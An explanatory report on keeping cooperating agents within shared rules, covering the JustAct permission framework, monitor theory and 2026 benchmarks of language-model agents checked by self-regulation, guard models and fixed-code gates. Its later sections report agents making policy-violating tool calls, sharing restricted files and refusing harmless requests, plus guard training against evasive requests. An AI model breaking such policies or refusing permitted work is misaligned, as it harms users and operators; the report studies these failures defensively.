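# Checking, trust and audit as ways to keep cooperating AI agents within their rules

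## What it means for an agent to be well-behaved

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act on shared resources and send each other messages. The agents may be people, organisations or programs, including those built on language models. When they belong to different organisations, nobody controls them all, and each must rely on the others to follow a common set of rules. An agent can check its own actions before taking them, demand proof from a peer, or trust the peer and leave auditors to find violations later. All of these methods require a definition of following the rules, which is hard to give when no agent knows all of the rules.

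Shared medical data illustrates the difficulty. Christopher Esterhuyse, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, notes in the doctoral thesis *Specification-centric multi-agent systems* (2025) that universities pool data on rare diseases. Suppose a hospital lets a research institute and an outside analyst work with its patient records. All three must follow European data protection law, the contracts between them and the terms of each patient's consent. Some of these rules are confidential. If the hospital published a rule that nobody may process a certain X-ray of a broken foot without Amy's consent, it would reveal medical information about Amy. The hospital therefore cannot publish all its rules, and the analyst has to act without having read them all.

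Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025) propose a framework for this situation in *JustAct+*. They presented a shorter version, *JustAct* (2024), at the FORTE conference on distributed systems in Groningen. The long version, from January 2025, replaces the earlier demonstration on medical data with a case study modelled on an existing medical data system, and adds a purpose-built policy language called Slick. A 2026 revision restates the definitions in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and changes some of the vocabulary. A "justification" in the 2025 text becomes a "payload" in the revision, and this report uses the newer word from here on.

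### Policies, statements and agreements

In JustAct, a policy is a machine-readable set of rules from which anyone can compute which facts are true and whether the policy is valid. For example, the Slick rule `wet if rained and not sunny` makes `wet` true whenever `rained` is true and `sunny` is not. A policy is invalid if the special fact `error` is true in it, and valid otherwise. To forbid something, an agent writes a rule that makes `error` true whenever that thing happens.

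Everyone who evaluates the same policy must get the same answer, no matter when they evaluate it. Esterhuyse and colleagues show why with an example. Amy processes medical data under a policy written in Prolog, an older logic language in which some computations never finish. Her check of the policy succeeds, but when an auditor runs the same check three hours later, it times out. The auditor cannot tell whether the policy was invalid or whether Amy built it to time out. If checks can fail this way, an honest Amy might not dare to act at all. Slick avoids the problem by setting a fixed limit on the computation and treating any policy that exceeds it as invalid.

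Agents put policies into messages, and each message has an author. A message becomes a *statement* once its author issues it. Anyone can write down a message that a hospital might have sent, but only the hospital can issue it. In practice, authors would sign their statements cryptographically, and other agents would ignore unsigned ones. Statements spread from peer to peer, perhaps slowly or only to selected agents, and agents are free to forget them.

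An *agreement* is a statement that all agents currently accept as a basis for action. Agreements are the only kind of information that all agents must keep synchronised. They are expected to change rarely, so that keeping them synchronised remains manageable.

Every action has an actor and a payload. The actor is the agent that takes the action and must answer for it. The payload is the collection of messages that the action carries to show that it is permitted. The actor names one agreement as the basis of the action and adds whatever statements are needed. The system adds a rule that identifies the actor, and the actor cannot remove this rule.

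### The permission test

An action is permitted if it meets three conditions:

$$permitted(c, a) = valid(a) \land sourced(c, a) \land based(c, a)$$

Here *a* is the action and *c* is the state of the system at that moment, meaning which messages agents have stated and which of those messages are agreements. The action is *valid* if the rules in its payload, taken together, do not make `error` true. It is *sourced* if every message in the payload is a real statement. It is *based* if the agreement that the actor named is current and included in the payload. An agent is well-behaved if all of its actions were permitted when it took them.

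A very small policy is enough to see how the conditions work together. Suppose Amy has stated the rule `error if bob reads data1`, and the agents have adopted this as their only agreement. Bob, another user, wants to read the dataset `data1`. For the action to have that effect, its payload has to contain the fact that Bob reads the data. The combined policy is then:

```
error if bob reads data1.
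bob reads data1.
actor bob.
```

The second line triggers the first, so `error` is true and the action is invalid. If Bob leaves out Amy's rule, the remaining lines make a valid policy, but the payload contains no agreement, so the action is not based. Bob also cannot invent a more convenient agreement and attach that, because the other agents have not accepted it. As long as Amy's rule is the only agreement, Bob cannot read `data1` and stay well-behaved, whatever the payload.

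The outcome would be different if Amy had stated the rule but nobody had adopted it as an agreement. Bob could then base the action on another agreement and leave out Amy's message. Issuing a statement therefore does not by itself bind anyone. Agreements bind because every payload must include one. The sourcing condition keeps out messages that nobody issued.

Time affects the conditions differently. A payload's validity never changes, because it depends only on what the payload contains, and a stated message remains stated. But agents can withdraw an agreement, and from then on nobody can base a new action on it. Earlier actions keep their status, because the test is whether each was permitted when the actor took it. In the 2025 text, every agreement applied at a numbered time, and a fourth condition required an action to be "current", meaning that its agreement applied at the present time.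 The 2026 revision drops the numbered times and includes this requirement in *based*.

### The hospital example

The case study in *JustAct+* has characters that are useful for discussing the rest of the subject. St. Antonius, a Dutch hospital, and SURF, a Dutch research institute, are real and contributed to a project on predicting how patients will respond to treatment, but their actions in the example are fictitious. Bob is invented, as are Amy, a data scientist who collects hospital statistics, and Dan, whom *JustAct+* calls a disruptor.

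The agents start with one agreement, which reproduces the rules of an existing medical data system called Brane. The most important rule is that nobody may run a task on a dataset, or on anything derived from it, without authorisation from the agent that controls the dataset.

SURF publishes a small program that counts the entries in a list. Amy then states the task of running SURF's program on the St. Antonius patient list and outputting the number of patients. St. Antonius issues a statement that makes the list available and declares that the hospital controls it. Dan sees this and states that Dan controls the list.

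Dan's statement is valid, and Dan is still well-behaved, because issuing a statement is not an action. But the statement has no effect, because actors choose which statements go into their payloads, and no actor has a reason to include one that only adds another party whose authorisation they would need. The hospital's claim has the same form, but the hospital put it in the same message as the rules that make the patient list available. Actors cannot take only part of a message, so any actor that wants the data must also accept the hospital's control. An agent's power in JustAct seems to come from having something that others need and attaching conditions to it.

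SURF offers to run Amy's task, but St. Antonius prefers to run it itself, since the work is light and the data are very sensitive. It authorises itself and acts, with a payload of five messages: the agreement, SURF's program, Amy's task and two statements of its own. It leaves out Dan's claim and SURF's offer. The action is permitted because all five messages are real statements, one of them is the current agreement, and together they do not make `error` true.

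Amy now wants to read the result and has the technical means to do so at once. But the number derives from the patient list, so the payload would have to include an authorisation from the hospital, St. Antonius, which has not stated one. Amy cannot write it on the hospital's behalf, because the system tags every rule with the author of the message it came from. Amy therefore waits until St. Antonius decides that a bare count of patients is not sensitive and states the authorisation. Amy then adds it to the payload and reads the number.

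St. Antonius never explains why it agreed. Nobody needs the explanation, because anyone who sees Amy's action can rerun the test on its payload and reach the same verdict. The framework therefore works even when no agent knows all the rules, since an observer needs to know only the messages in the payload and the current agreements.

### What the definition leaves out

"Well-behaved" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because it applies only to an agent's actions, and passing on a message does not count as an action. In a later scenario, St. Antonius sends SURF a statement that names some of its patients, so that SURF can check their consent. SURF would still be well-behaved if it forwarded that statement to Dan. Esterhuyse and colleagues list this as a limitation of the framework and hope to regulate communication in future work.

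Doing nothing is never a violation, so an agent with a legal duty to erase a record by Friday could miss the deadline and still count as well-behaved. Making later permissions depend on earlier actions can approximate some duties. This works when the agent will want something later, but it does not help much with deadlines. The rules in the case study also do not check the contents of data. They can determine whether St. Antonius may write a patient count, but not whether the count is correct.

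These gaps matter for every way of checking agents against the rules. An audit that finds no prohibited action shows that the agents met the three conditions, but not that they were honest or discreet, or that the agreement was sensible.

The agents can repair a bad agreement. In the last scenario, SURF regrets having released its counting program without conditions, and the agents adopt a new agreement that gives SURF a say over its use. Later, an administrator suspects that Dan has obtained sensitive data and suspends all agreements. With no agreement in force, no action can be based on one, so every well-behaved agent has to stop until the administrator has investigated, which in this case reveals a false alarm. The weakness of this emergency stop is that it halts only the agents that keep to the rules. If Dan had found a hole in the data store, the suspension alone would not have closed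 it.

### Defining good behaviour and enforcing it

That weakness follows from a deliberate choice in JustAct to define which actions are permitted and treat enforcement as "an orthogonal matter". A system built on JustAct may use *ex-ante enforcement*, which prevents prohibited actions, or *ex-post enforcement*, which detects them afterwards and responds with penalties or repair. A central authority can enforce the rules, or the agents can do it among themselves.

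Whether a system prevents prohibited actions or enforces its rules afterwards changes what agents can count on. If prevention is reliable, an agent can plan on the assumption that prohibited actions will not happen. If enforcement comes afterwards, the agent has to allow for some violations and their consequences, such as punishment or tighter rules. Both the 2025 text and the 2026 revision leave the choice between the two out of scope. Their prototype lets agents do as they please and records everything, so that an outside auditor can later identify each prohibited action. A complete and truthful record is convenient for a demonstration, but organisations that run their own separate systems would have to work to get one.

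Researchers on multi-agent systems made a similar distinction long before JustAct. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) contrasts *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible but takes away some of the agents' autonomy, with sanctions, which work like fines. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) calls these two approaches "regimented" and "regulated" enforcement. It also describes a model of sanctioning that needs two stores of information, one for the norms and their sanctions and one for past sanctions and their outcomes.

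*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, points out two drawbacks of regimentation. Somebody has to be able to build the barrier, for instance by programming the agent directly. The barrier also allows no exceptions, even for a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. The first drawback is serious when agents come from different organisations. For example, St. Antonius can lock its own database, but it cannot reprogram Amy's software.

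Regimentation and ex-ante enforcement are similar, but they differ in whether the agent could still break the rule. A permission gate, which is software outside the agent that allows or blocks each proposed action, is regimentation if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that checks its own action and then refrains has also prevented a violation in advance, but it could have gone ahead, and its peers have only its word or its record as evidence that it will refrain next time.

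### Strategies for agents that work together

The 2025 text expects a mix of approaches in practice and sketches, in a single paragraph, how different agents might behave. Benevolent agents check that each action is permitted before they take it. Cautious agents wait for proof from a peer before they accept its action. Agents with limited resources assume that their peers' actions are permitted and rely on auditors to punish violations afterwards. The text does not compare these strategies.

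Each strategy is paired with a type of agent, but one agent could easily follow all of them because they serve different purposes. Self-checking governs the agent's own actions. Waiting for proof and trusting are alternative responses to a peer's action, and the agent has to choose between them for each action. Auditing comes later, and anyone who can see the action and its payload can do it, including an agent that had no part in the original exchange.

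Amy, for instance, might check every action of her own, since the actor has to find a payload that passes the test anyway. She might also require proof before using a result from Dan, but accept what St. Antonius says without proof. The paper gives a similar case with Bob. If an agreement requires Amy's confirmation for every action, she can start working with a dataset and trust that Bob will not delete it in the meantime. If Bob deletes it anyway, every observer will agree that he broke the rules, but the data will still be lost.

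Whatever the mix of checking, trust and audit, Esterhuyse and colleagues think it sensible to require that actors always be ready to prove their actions were permitted, and that they be unable to hide those actions. If an action is hidden, peers cannot ask for proof that it was permitted and auditors cannot examine it.

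## How an agent checks its own permission before acting

An agent that checks itself starts from something it wants to happen. Amy, for example, wants to read the number of patients at St. Antonius. Esterhuyse and colleagues call such an outcome an *effect*. In their medical case study, every effect consists of an agent reading or writing a piece of data. The agent has to find an action that has this effect and also passes the permission test:

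$$justifies(c, a, e) = effect\text{-}of(a, e) \land permitted(c, a)$$

*e* is the desired effect, and *a* and *c* are again the action and the state of the system. An action has an effect if the rules in its payload make that effect true. The payload therefore determines both what the action does and whether it is permitted. Amy cannot justify reading the patient list with a harmless payload about something else, because an action with that payload would not have the effect of reading the list.

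The agent first searches the current agreements and the statements it knows for a payload with the right effect. It then runs the permission test on that payload and acts if the test succeeds. If the test fails, the agent can try another payload, issue a new statement, ask a peer for one, or do nothing.

### Amy's search for a permission

Amy reasons backwards from the effect she wants, which is to read the patient count. Under the agreement, an agent reads a piece of data when it executes a task that has the data as an input. No existing task would let her do this, so she states a new one, called `end`, whose only input is the count.

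The agreement then forces more messages into her payload. In the 2025 version by Esterhuyse and colleagues, the chain runs as follows:

- Nobody may execute a task before the tasks that produce its inputs, so Amy needs the hospital's statement that it ran the count.
- Nobody may execute a task that its creator has not marked as ready. Amy therefore needs her own earlier statement, which marks the counting task as ready and also lists its inputs.
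- Those inputs are SURF's counting program and the patient list, so she needs the statements that provide them.
- The hospital's statement about the patient list also declares that the hospital controls it, so the hospital must authorise Amy's new task, which uses a number derived from the list.

No statement contains that authorisation. If Amy runs the test on what she has, `error` will be true. In the 2026 revision, most of the agreement's rules attach a reason to the error, so an agent can learn from a failed check whom to ask. In Amy's case, the output would show that an authorisation from St. Antonius is missing.

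Amy could act before St. Antonius states the authorisation, but she waits. Once it does, her payload consists of the agreement and six statements, the test succeeds, and she reads the count.

The example depends heavily on the readiness rule. Amy assembles the payload herself, so she can leave out any message the agreement does not force her to include. Without the readiness rule, she could omit the statement listing the counting task's inputs, and nothing in the payload would then connect the count to the patient list or the hospital. In the 2026 revision, Esterhuyse and colleagues still describe the readiness requirement in words, but the agreement they print no longer contains the rule. Under the printed rules, Amy could apparently read the count without authorisation, using a payload of only three messages (the agreement, her new task and the hospital's statement that it ran the count).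 A self-check would not reveal the mistake, because it tests an action against the agreement as written.

### Why searching is harder than testing

To test a given payload, the Slick interpreter applies the payload's rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts, and then looks for `error`. Some rules would make it run forever. For example, the rule `f X if X` turns any fact `a` into `f a`, then `f (f a)`, and so on.

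Slick stops such rules with a fixed limit on computation. In the 2026 case study, the limit is 30,000 inference steps, and any policy that exceeds it counts as invalid. (The 2025 version instead limited how deeply facts could be nested.) A fixed limit makes validity *decidable*, meaning that a procedure can always determine in finite time whether a policy is valid. Because the limit counts steps rather than seconds, an auditor with a slow computer gets the same answer as Amy did with a fast one, provided they use the same interpreter and limit. However, the interpreter also rejects some harmless policies that would have finished a little later.

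Finding a payload is much harder. With *k* agreements to choose from and *n* other statements, an agent could assemble up to

$$k \times 2^n$$

different payloads. By the time Amy reads the count, the hospital example has one agreement and eight other statements, including Dan's claim and SURF's unused offer, which gives 256 possibilities. With thirty statements there would be more than a billion. And this counts only statements that already exist, whereas Amy needed two new ones, her own task and the hospital's authorisation.

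An agent cannot discard every combination that fails and build only on those that pass, because Slick rules can depend on something being absent. The rule `error if not amy confirms` makes a payload invalid until somebody adds Amy's confirmation, while `error if amy confirms` makes it invalid once somebody does. SURF's offer to run Amy's task, for example, is invalid alone and could become part of a valid payload only if the hospital authorised SURF to do the work.

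In practice an agent can avoid most of the search. Reasoning backwards, as Amy did, rules out most combinations from the start. A well-designed agreement also narrows the search. In the case study, any action that executes a task needs at least one statement from the agent that created the task, so the actor knows where to begin. Agents can also ignore statements that look too complicated to be worth using, or learn from each other's payloads. For example, when Bob sets up a joint computation with SURF and the hospital, he can act first and send SURF his action as a guide.

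The amount of computation the search would need in a realistic system is still unknown. Esterhuyse and colleagues timed their five scenarios at roughly one to two milliseconds each, but the agents followed scripts, and Amy's script listed in advance the six statements to wait for. These timings suggest that testing is fast in a small system, but they are little evidence of how fast searching would be. The 2026 revision leaves an analysis of the computation needed for searching out of scope.

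### Doing nothing is always allowed

An agent that cannot find a payload can always do nothing, which also protects it from rules too complicated for it. For example, Bob may drop an action because he cannot prove quickly enough that it is valid. An auditor has less freedom because it must judge whatever actions the agents took.

The drawback is that useful work may never happen. St. Antonius can delay an authorisation, or make a refusal look like inactivity, to hide its reasoning. Amy then cannot tell whether the hospital has refused her request or has not yet dealt with it, and she could wait forever without anybody breaking a rule.

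Duties are a bigger problem, since neglecting one is never a violation in JustAct. If the hospital has to erase a record by Friday, its self-check won't alert it as the deadline nears, because the check runs only when the hospital considers acting. The search for a valid payload can also take so long that an agent misses a deadline it wants to meet. For these reasons, Esterhuyse and colleagues consider JustAct unsuitable for systems that depend on timely, coordinated action.

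A variant of JustAct, still in development, would include obligations that actions can change. It would also need a safeguard so that agents are not punished for obligations they do not know about. That seems difficult, because JustAct is designed to let agents work without seeing every statement, and an agent could try to escape a duty by avoiding the message that imposes it.

### The gap between the check and the action

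A successful check shows only that Amy's action is permitted at that moment. If an administrator suspends all agreements between her check and her action, the action becomes prohibited even though her payload hasn't changed. Programmers call this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

The gap is manageable because, as Esterhuyse and colleagues prove, a permission can lapse only if its agreement does. Amy can therefore do the search and the full test well in advance. Just before acting, she only needs to confirm that the agreement is still in force.

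That last lookup is easy in the prototype, where all agents share one view of the agreements. In a system spread over several organisations, agents may not learn of a withdrawal immediately. Esterhuyse and colleagues sketch one alternative, in which a designated agent approves an agreement for particular times and each action carries proof of that approval. The agents would then have to synchronise only their clocks, for instance by GPS. But nobody could revoke an approval once given, so an emergency stop would have to wait until the approval expired. Shorter approvals would reduce the wait but need more frequent renewal.

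The prototype has a second gap after the action. Amy first takes the action and then asks the data store for the data. The store checks only that she took the action and that reading this data is one of the action's effects. If an administrator suspended the agreements after the action but before the request, the store would apparently still hand over the data.

### What a monitor can prevent

Some of these difficulties would remain even if a separate program watched Amy and stopped her in time. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what such a program can achieve by observing a system step by step and halting it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way.

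A monitor of this kind sees only what has happened so far in the current run. It cannot see the future, or what the system might have done in other circumstances. Any rule it enforces must therefore judge each run on its own. Let $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ mean that the run $\sigma$ is acceptable. The rule must also meet two further requirements:

$$\neg \hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma : \neg \hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$$

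$$\neg \hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i : \neg \hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$$

The first formula means that once a partial run $\tau$ is unacceptable, no continuation can make it acceptable. Otherwise, halting the system at that point would not be justified. The second means that every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after some finite number of steps *i*, so the monitor has a definite point at which to intervene. Rules that meet all these requirements are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens.

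"Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property, and the monitor only needs to remember whether the system has read a file. "Whoever takes payment must eventually deliver" is not a safety property, because a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking the money but can't prevent the seller from stopping work altogether. Rules about whether information leaks from one variable to another aren't safety properties either, because the answer depends on what would have happened in other runs.

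A monitor can enforce a rule only if it is a safety property, but not every safety property is enforceable. A rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But the monitor cannot enforce it, since time keeps passing after the system is halted. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts the system's own steps instead of seconds. The hospital's duty to erase a record by Friday has the same problem. Even if JustAct could express the duty, a monitor that can only halt the hospital's software could not make the hospital fulfil it. Basin (2012) later refined this analysis by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

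JustAct's permission test is easier to enforce. A prohibited action happens at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does later makes it permitted. Good behaviour in JustAct's sense is therefore a safety property, and a monitor that can run the test and block the action can enforce it.

Monitors that can do more than halt a system can enforce more rules. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) proved that monitors that can also suppress a single action or insert a new one can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Such a monitor could hold back a customer's payment until the seller delivers, and then release it. It might also erase the hospital's record on Thursday evening, if it had access to the record and the authority to delete it. However, if the monitor suppresses an action and the program carries on as though it had happened, later steps may go wrong.

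### Moving the check outside the agent

The main objection to self-checking is that it protects others only if the agent is willing and able to do it. Dan can skip the check whenever he likes. A well-meaning agent might consult an outdated agreement, and an agent built on a language model might misjudge what a rule requires. In each case, the result for St. Antonius is that somebody has read data without permission.

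The usual reply is to move the check into a permission gate outside the agent. According to Schneider's analysis, the gate must detect every relevant step, be able to stop it, and be protected from tampering by the agent. Detecting every step is difficult, because a rule against sending messages works only if the gate recognises every way of sending one, and some of these may be deep in the system. Likewise, a gate in front of the hospital's patient database gives little protection if Amy can get the same list from a backup.

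The JustAct prototype already contains part of a gate. It refuses any action whose payload includes a message that the actor has not received as a real statement, and the data store refuses any read that does not correspond to an action. But neither component checks that the payload is valid or that its agreement is current, so Dan could take a prohibited action and still obtain the data. Adding these two checks to the data store would prevent this. Looking up the agreement at the moment of the read would also narrow the gap between action and access. The gate would not have to search for anything, because the actor would still supply the payload.

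No organisation can control everything its partners do, but each can guard its own resources. Schneider shows that several monitors working together enforce all of their separate rules. St. Antonius could guard its patient list while SURF guarded its computers, without either controlling Amy's software. But once Amy has legitimately copied the patient count to her own machine, the hospital's monitor can't control what she does with it.

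A gate also doesn't correct a bad agreement. The three-message payload that appears to let Amy read the count without authorisation would pass a gate, just as it passes her own check.

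## How well permission checks work in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling *tools*, which are functions such as `cancel_reservation` or `send_email`. Before each call, the agent can check whether the policy permits it, a second model can judge it, or fixed code can allow or block it. Several research teams tested these arrangements in 2026. Their experiments show how reliably each kind of check recognises a prohibited action. None of the teams used JustAct, and their agents followed one operator's rules rather than an agreement between organisations, so the experiments don't show whether agents can assemble payloads from other agents' statements.

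Much of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can read and change a database. A written policy states what the agent may do. For example, the airline agent may not modify basic economy flights, and must get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Many of the airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy prohibits it. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, and in some tasks the correct outcome is to refuse the customer and change nothing.

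### Agents that regulate themselves

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with and without the policy in its instructions. The test has 1,374 episodes in simulated business systems. Half contain harmless requests, and half contain requests that lead towards a violation. Every violation involves a tool that the agent is allowed to use, so the agent has to check details such as whether a transfer exceeds a $500 limit.

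Without the policy, the agent carried out a prohibited call in over 98% of the threatening episodes. That figure is so high mostly because Shang and colleagues collected the prohibited calls from an agent that had not seen the policy. With the policy, the figure fell to 14.77% in scenarios related to their training data and 13.16% in less related ones. The agent also wrongly refused 8.79% and 9.21% of the harmless requests in the two groups, respectively.

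The smaller open model gemma-4-26B did much worse on tau2-bench. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran it on 50 airline tasks, five times each. It made 353 calls that changed the database, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke at least one of 16 policy clauses that the researchers had encoded for measurement. On 114 retail tasks, run four times each, 188 of 611 such calls (30.8%) broke an encoded clause. Llama-3.3-70B did worse than gemma-4-26B on the airline tasks, with violations in 359 of 413 calls (86.9%).

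These rates depend heavily on how one reads the confirmation clause. The checker Yu and colleagues used requires a fresh "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, gemma's rates fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of 160 calls, and it agreed with the checker on only about half. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause, 30 were factual mistakes by Claude, three were violations the checker had missed, and one remained unresolved.

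*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses a narrower measure on the same version of tau2-bench. Im counted the conversations in which gpt-4.1 or gpt-4.1-mini changed the database when the task called for no change. Without a gate, this happened in 58 of 300 airline conversations (19.3%) and 2 of 240 retail conversations (0.8%). An agent that makes the right change without first asking the customer violates the policy under Yu and colleagues' measure but not under Im's. The models also differ, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other.

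### When the agent cannot see the deciding facts

An agent may know the rules and still lack the facts it needs to apply them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", which includes guidance on pay that only managers and the personnel department may see. Nothing in the file name or the folder listing shows this restriction, so the assistant shares all three files.

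Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones. Wu and Gong tested two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and three GPT models (GPT-5.4, its smaller version GPT-5.4 nano, and GPT-5 mini), and reviewed all 600 results by hand. Each model violated the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases (90% to 98%). But in this condition the models had seen neither the rules nor the facts about particular files and people, and they had been told to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. When the researchers added the general rules but still withheld those facts, violations fell from 286 to 122 of 300 risky cases (40.7%), with rates ranging from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. Rules alone can apparently make some models more careful, even when they cannot tell which file is the problem.

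Wu and Gong propose giving the missing facts to a separate program, Sentinel. It keeps a model of the organisation's contacts, documents, projects and groups, with details such as who may see a document and whether a contact still works there. When an agent proposes an action, Sentinel works out what the action would change, applies the changes to a temporary copy of this model and tests the copy against seven rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to clarify.

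For example, an agent might read an overview written for partners, then an internal financial report, and then try to email a summary of both to Tom, who works for another company. Sentinel allows the reading but remembers both documents. When the agent tries to send the email, Sentinel adds a link from each document to Tom in the temporary copy. By default, every such link must satisfy

$$scope(d) \leq scope(r)$$

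where *d* is the document, *r* is the recipient, and the scopes run from External through Team and Internal to Restricted. The overview is exempt because partners may see it. The report is Internal and Tom is External, so Sentinel blocks the email. This is a finer version of Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file.

Wu and Gong ran Sentinel on recordings of the models' actions, with complete information about the simulated organisation. It blocked 267 of 304 violations and raised five false alarms, for an accuracy of 93.0%. In ten of the 37 violations it missed, Sentinel asked for clarification, which the researchers did not count as stopping the violation. A simple filter that searched the visible text for sensitive terms caught only 40% of the violations. Because the recorded actions were already complete, the test did not show how an agent would respond to a block.

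Sentinel also needs someone to keep its information complete. In a separate simulation, it caught every violation when it had all the facts. After Wu and Gong removed a random 10% of the contacts, documents and other entries, it caught 86.8% on average, and after they removed half, it caught 51.6%. It raised no false alarms at any of these levels.

In JustAct's hospital example, a missing authorisation delays Amy instead of letting a violation through. When information is incomplete, a rule that requires permission is therefore safer than one that blocks an action only when there is a reason to object, but it delays more legitimate work.

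### A second model as judge

Shang and colleagues also tested whether a separate model, called a guard, makes better decisions than the agent itself. The guard sees the request, the proposed call, the policy and the relevant data before the call runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the guard over ten rounds. In each round, another model wrote new requests, including some meant to evade the guard. The researchers ran the resulting calls in an isolated system to observe their effects, then trained the guard on equal numbers of permitted and prohibited calls.

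The table gives results for the 1,070 episodes whose scenarios are related to the training data.

| Who checks the call | Threatening episodes with a violation | Harmless episodes with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, regulating itself | 14.77% | 8.79% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised guard | 32.52% | 2.80% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.64% | 15.14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.47% | 5.23% |
| Phi-4 | 14.95% | 28.41% |
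| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.63% | 3.55% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.22% | 7.48% |

A second model is therefore not always better than self-regulation. Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer errors of both kinds than the self-regulating agent, while GPT-6-luna made more of both. The trained guard let the fewest violations through, and it still performed well in the less related scenarios (7.89%, with 5.92% of harmless episodes refused). But the comparison with self-regulation is not quite even, because the guards judged a fixed list of calls and the self-regulating agent could change its plan.

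The training seems to have changed mainly how readily the guard blocks calls. The guard rates each call from 0 to 4, and only a 4 stops the call. Before training, Qwen3-14B already rated 96.67% of prohibited calls as suspicious (2 or higher), but it often did not block them. After training, that share was almost the same, at 96.84%.

Im found a similar problem with strictness in models that judge finished conversations. Two human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change. A gpt-4.1-mini judge approved all 11, with or without the policy. The stronger gpt-5.6 Sol approved six of them without the policy and none with it, but with the policy it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. Judging a whole conversation afterwards differs from judging a single call in advance, but the result suggests that a model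 that catches more violations may simply be rejecting more of everything.

Checking with a second model also takes time. Yu and colleagues reimplemented a published design in which a judge model reads the whole dialogue before every database change. Airline conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds with the judge and 21.3 seconds with their fixed-code gate. The judge needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the gate needed none and decided in microseconds. Task success did not differ significantly between the two. But when they replaced the judge model with one they could run locally, the share of tasks that the agent passed in all five attempts fell from 38% to 16%.

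### Turning a written policy into fixed code

Fixed code gives the same result every time, but somebody has to write it. Yu and colleagues automate most of this work with NOMOS. The program splits a written policy into clauses, and a language model makes five attempts at proposing rules for each clause, choosing from a list of conditions prepared by people. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects defective proposals, keeps those that appear in a majority of the attempts, and loads them into a permission gate.

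Each rule specifies a condition and the tools it applies to. Some rules block a call if their condition holds. For example, the rule for "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" blocks the tool that changes flights if the booking is in basic economy. Other rules block a call until their condition holds, such as the rule that requires the customer's confirmation. If the relevant fact is missing, the basic economy rule allows the call and the confirmation rule blocks it. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent cannot satisfy the confirmation rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

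Many of the proposed rules would not have worked. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline proposals (37%) and 7 of 53 retail proposals (13%):

- Four retail proposals blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookup tools that the agent needs to authenticate anyone. No retail conversation could have got past this point.
- Five airline proposals required the customer's confirmation before the agent could merely look something up.
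- Eight airline proposals and one retail proposal relied on a detail that the tool in question does not take as input.
- Five airline proposals set a condition that nothing in the system could ever meet, such as authentication in a system with no tool for it.
- Eleven airline proposals and two retail proposals applied to all tools and could not be narrowed down.

NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped proposals without majority support, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. It also uses simple checks to remove defects. When Yu and colleagues switched these checks off in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. The checks were still needed with a more powerful model, which produced some of the same defects.

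These checks can show that a rule can work, but not that it matches the policy's meaning. In a telephone-company example, the policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The JustAct agreement that lacks its readiness rule has a similar fault.

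### Fewer violations and fewer actions

With its rules in place, the NOMOS gate sharply reduced gemma's violations. *Safe completion* in the table is the share of conversations in which the agent completed the task without breaking any of the encoded clauses.

| | Database changes | Violations | Tasks passed | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 39.2% | 32.4% |
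| Airline, gate | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| Retail, gate | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The researchers measured violations with a separate set of rules that they wrote by hand, because using the gate's own rules would have been circular. Most of the remaining violations come from gaps in what NOMOS encoded. In retail, for example, 21 of the 40 involved two clauses for which the gate had no rule.

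The gate does not seem to have reduced violations mainly by stopping the agent from working. It refused 226 calls, and airline changes fell from 353 to 116, but the number of changes that complied with the encoded clauses fell only from 119 to 113. Safe completion also rose by 15 percentage points. Unlike the violation rate, which would be zero for an agent that did nothing, safe completion counts inactivity as a failure if the task needed a change.

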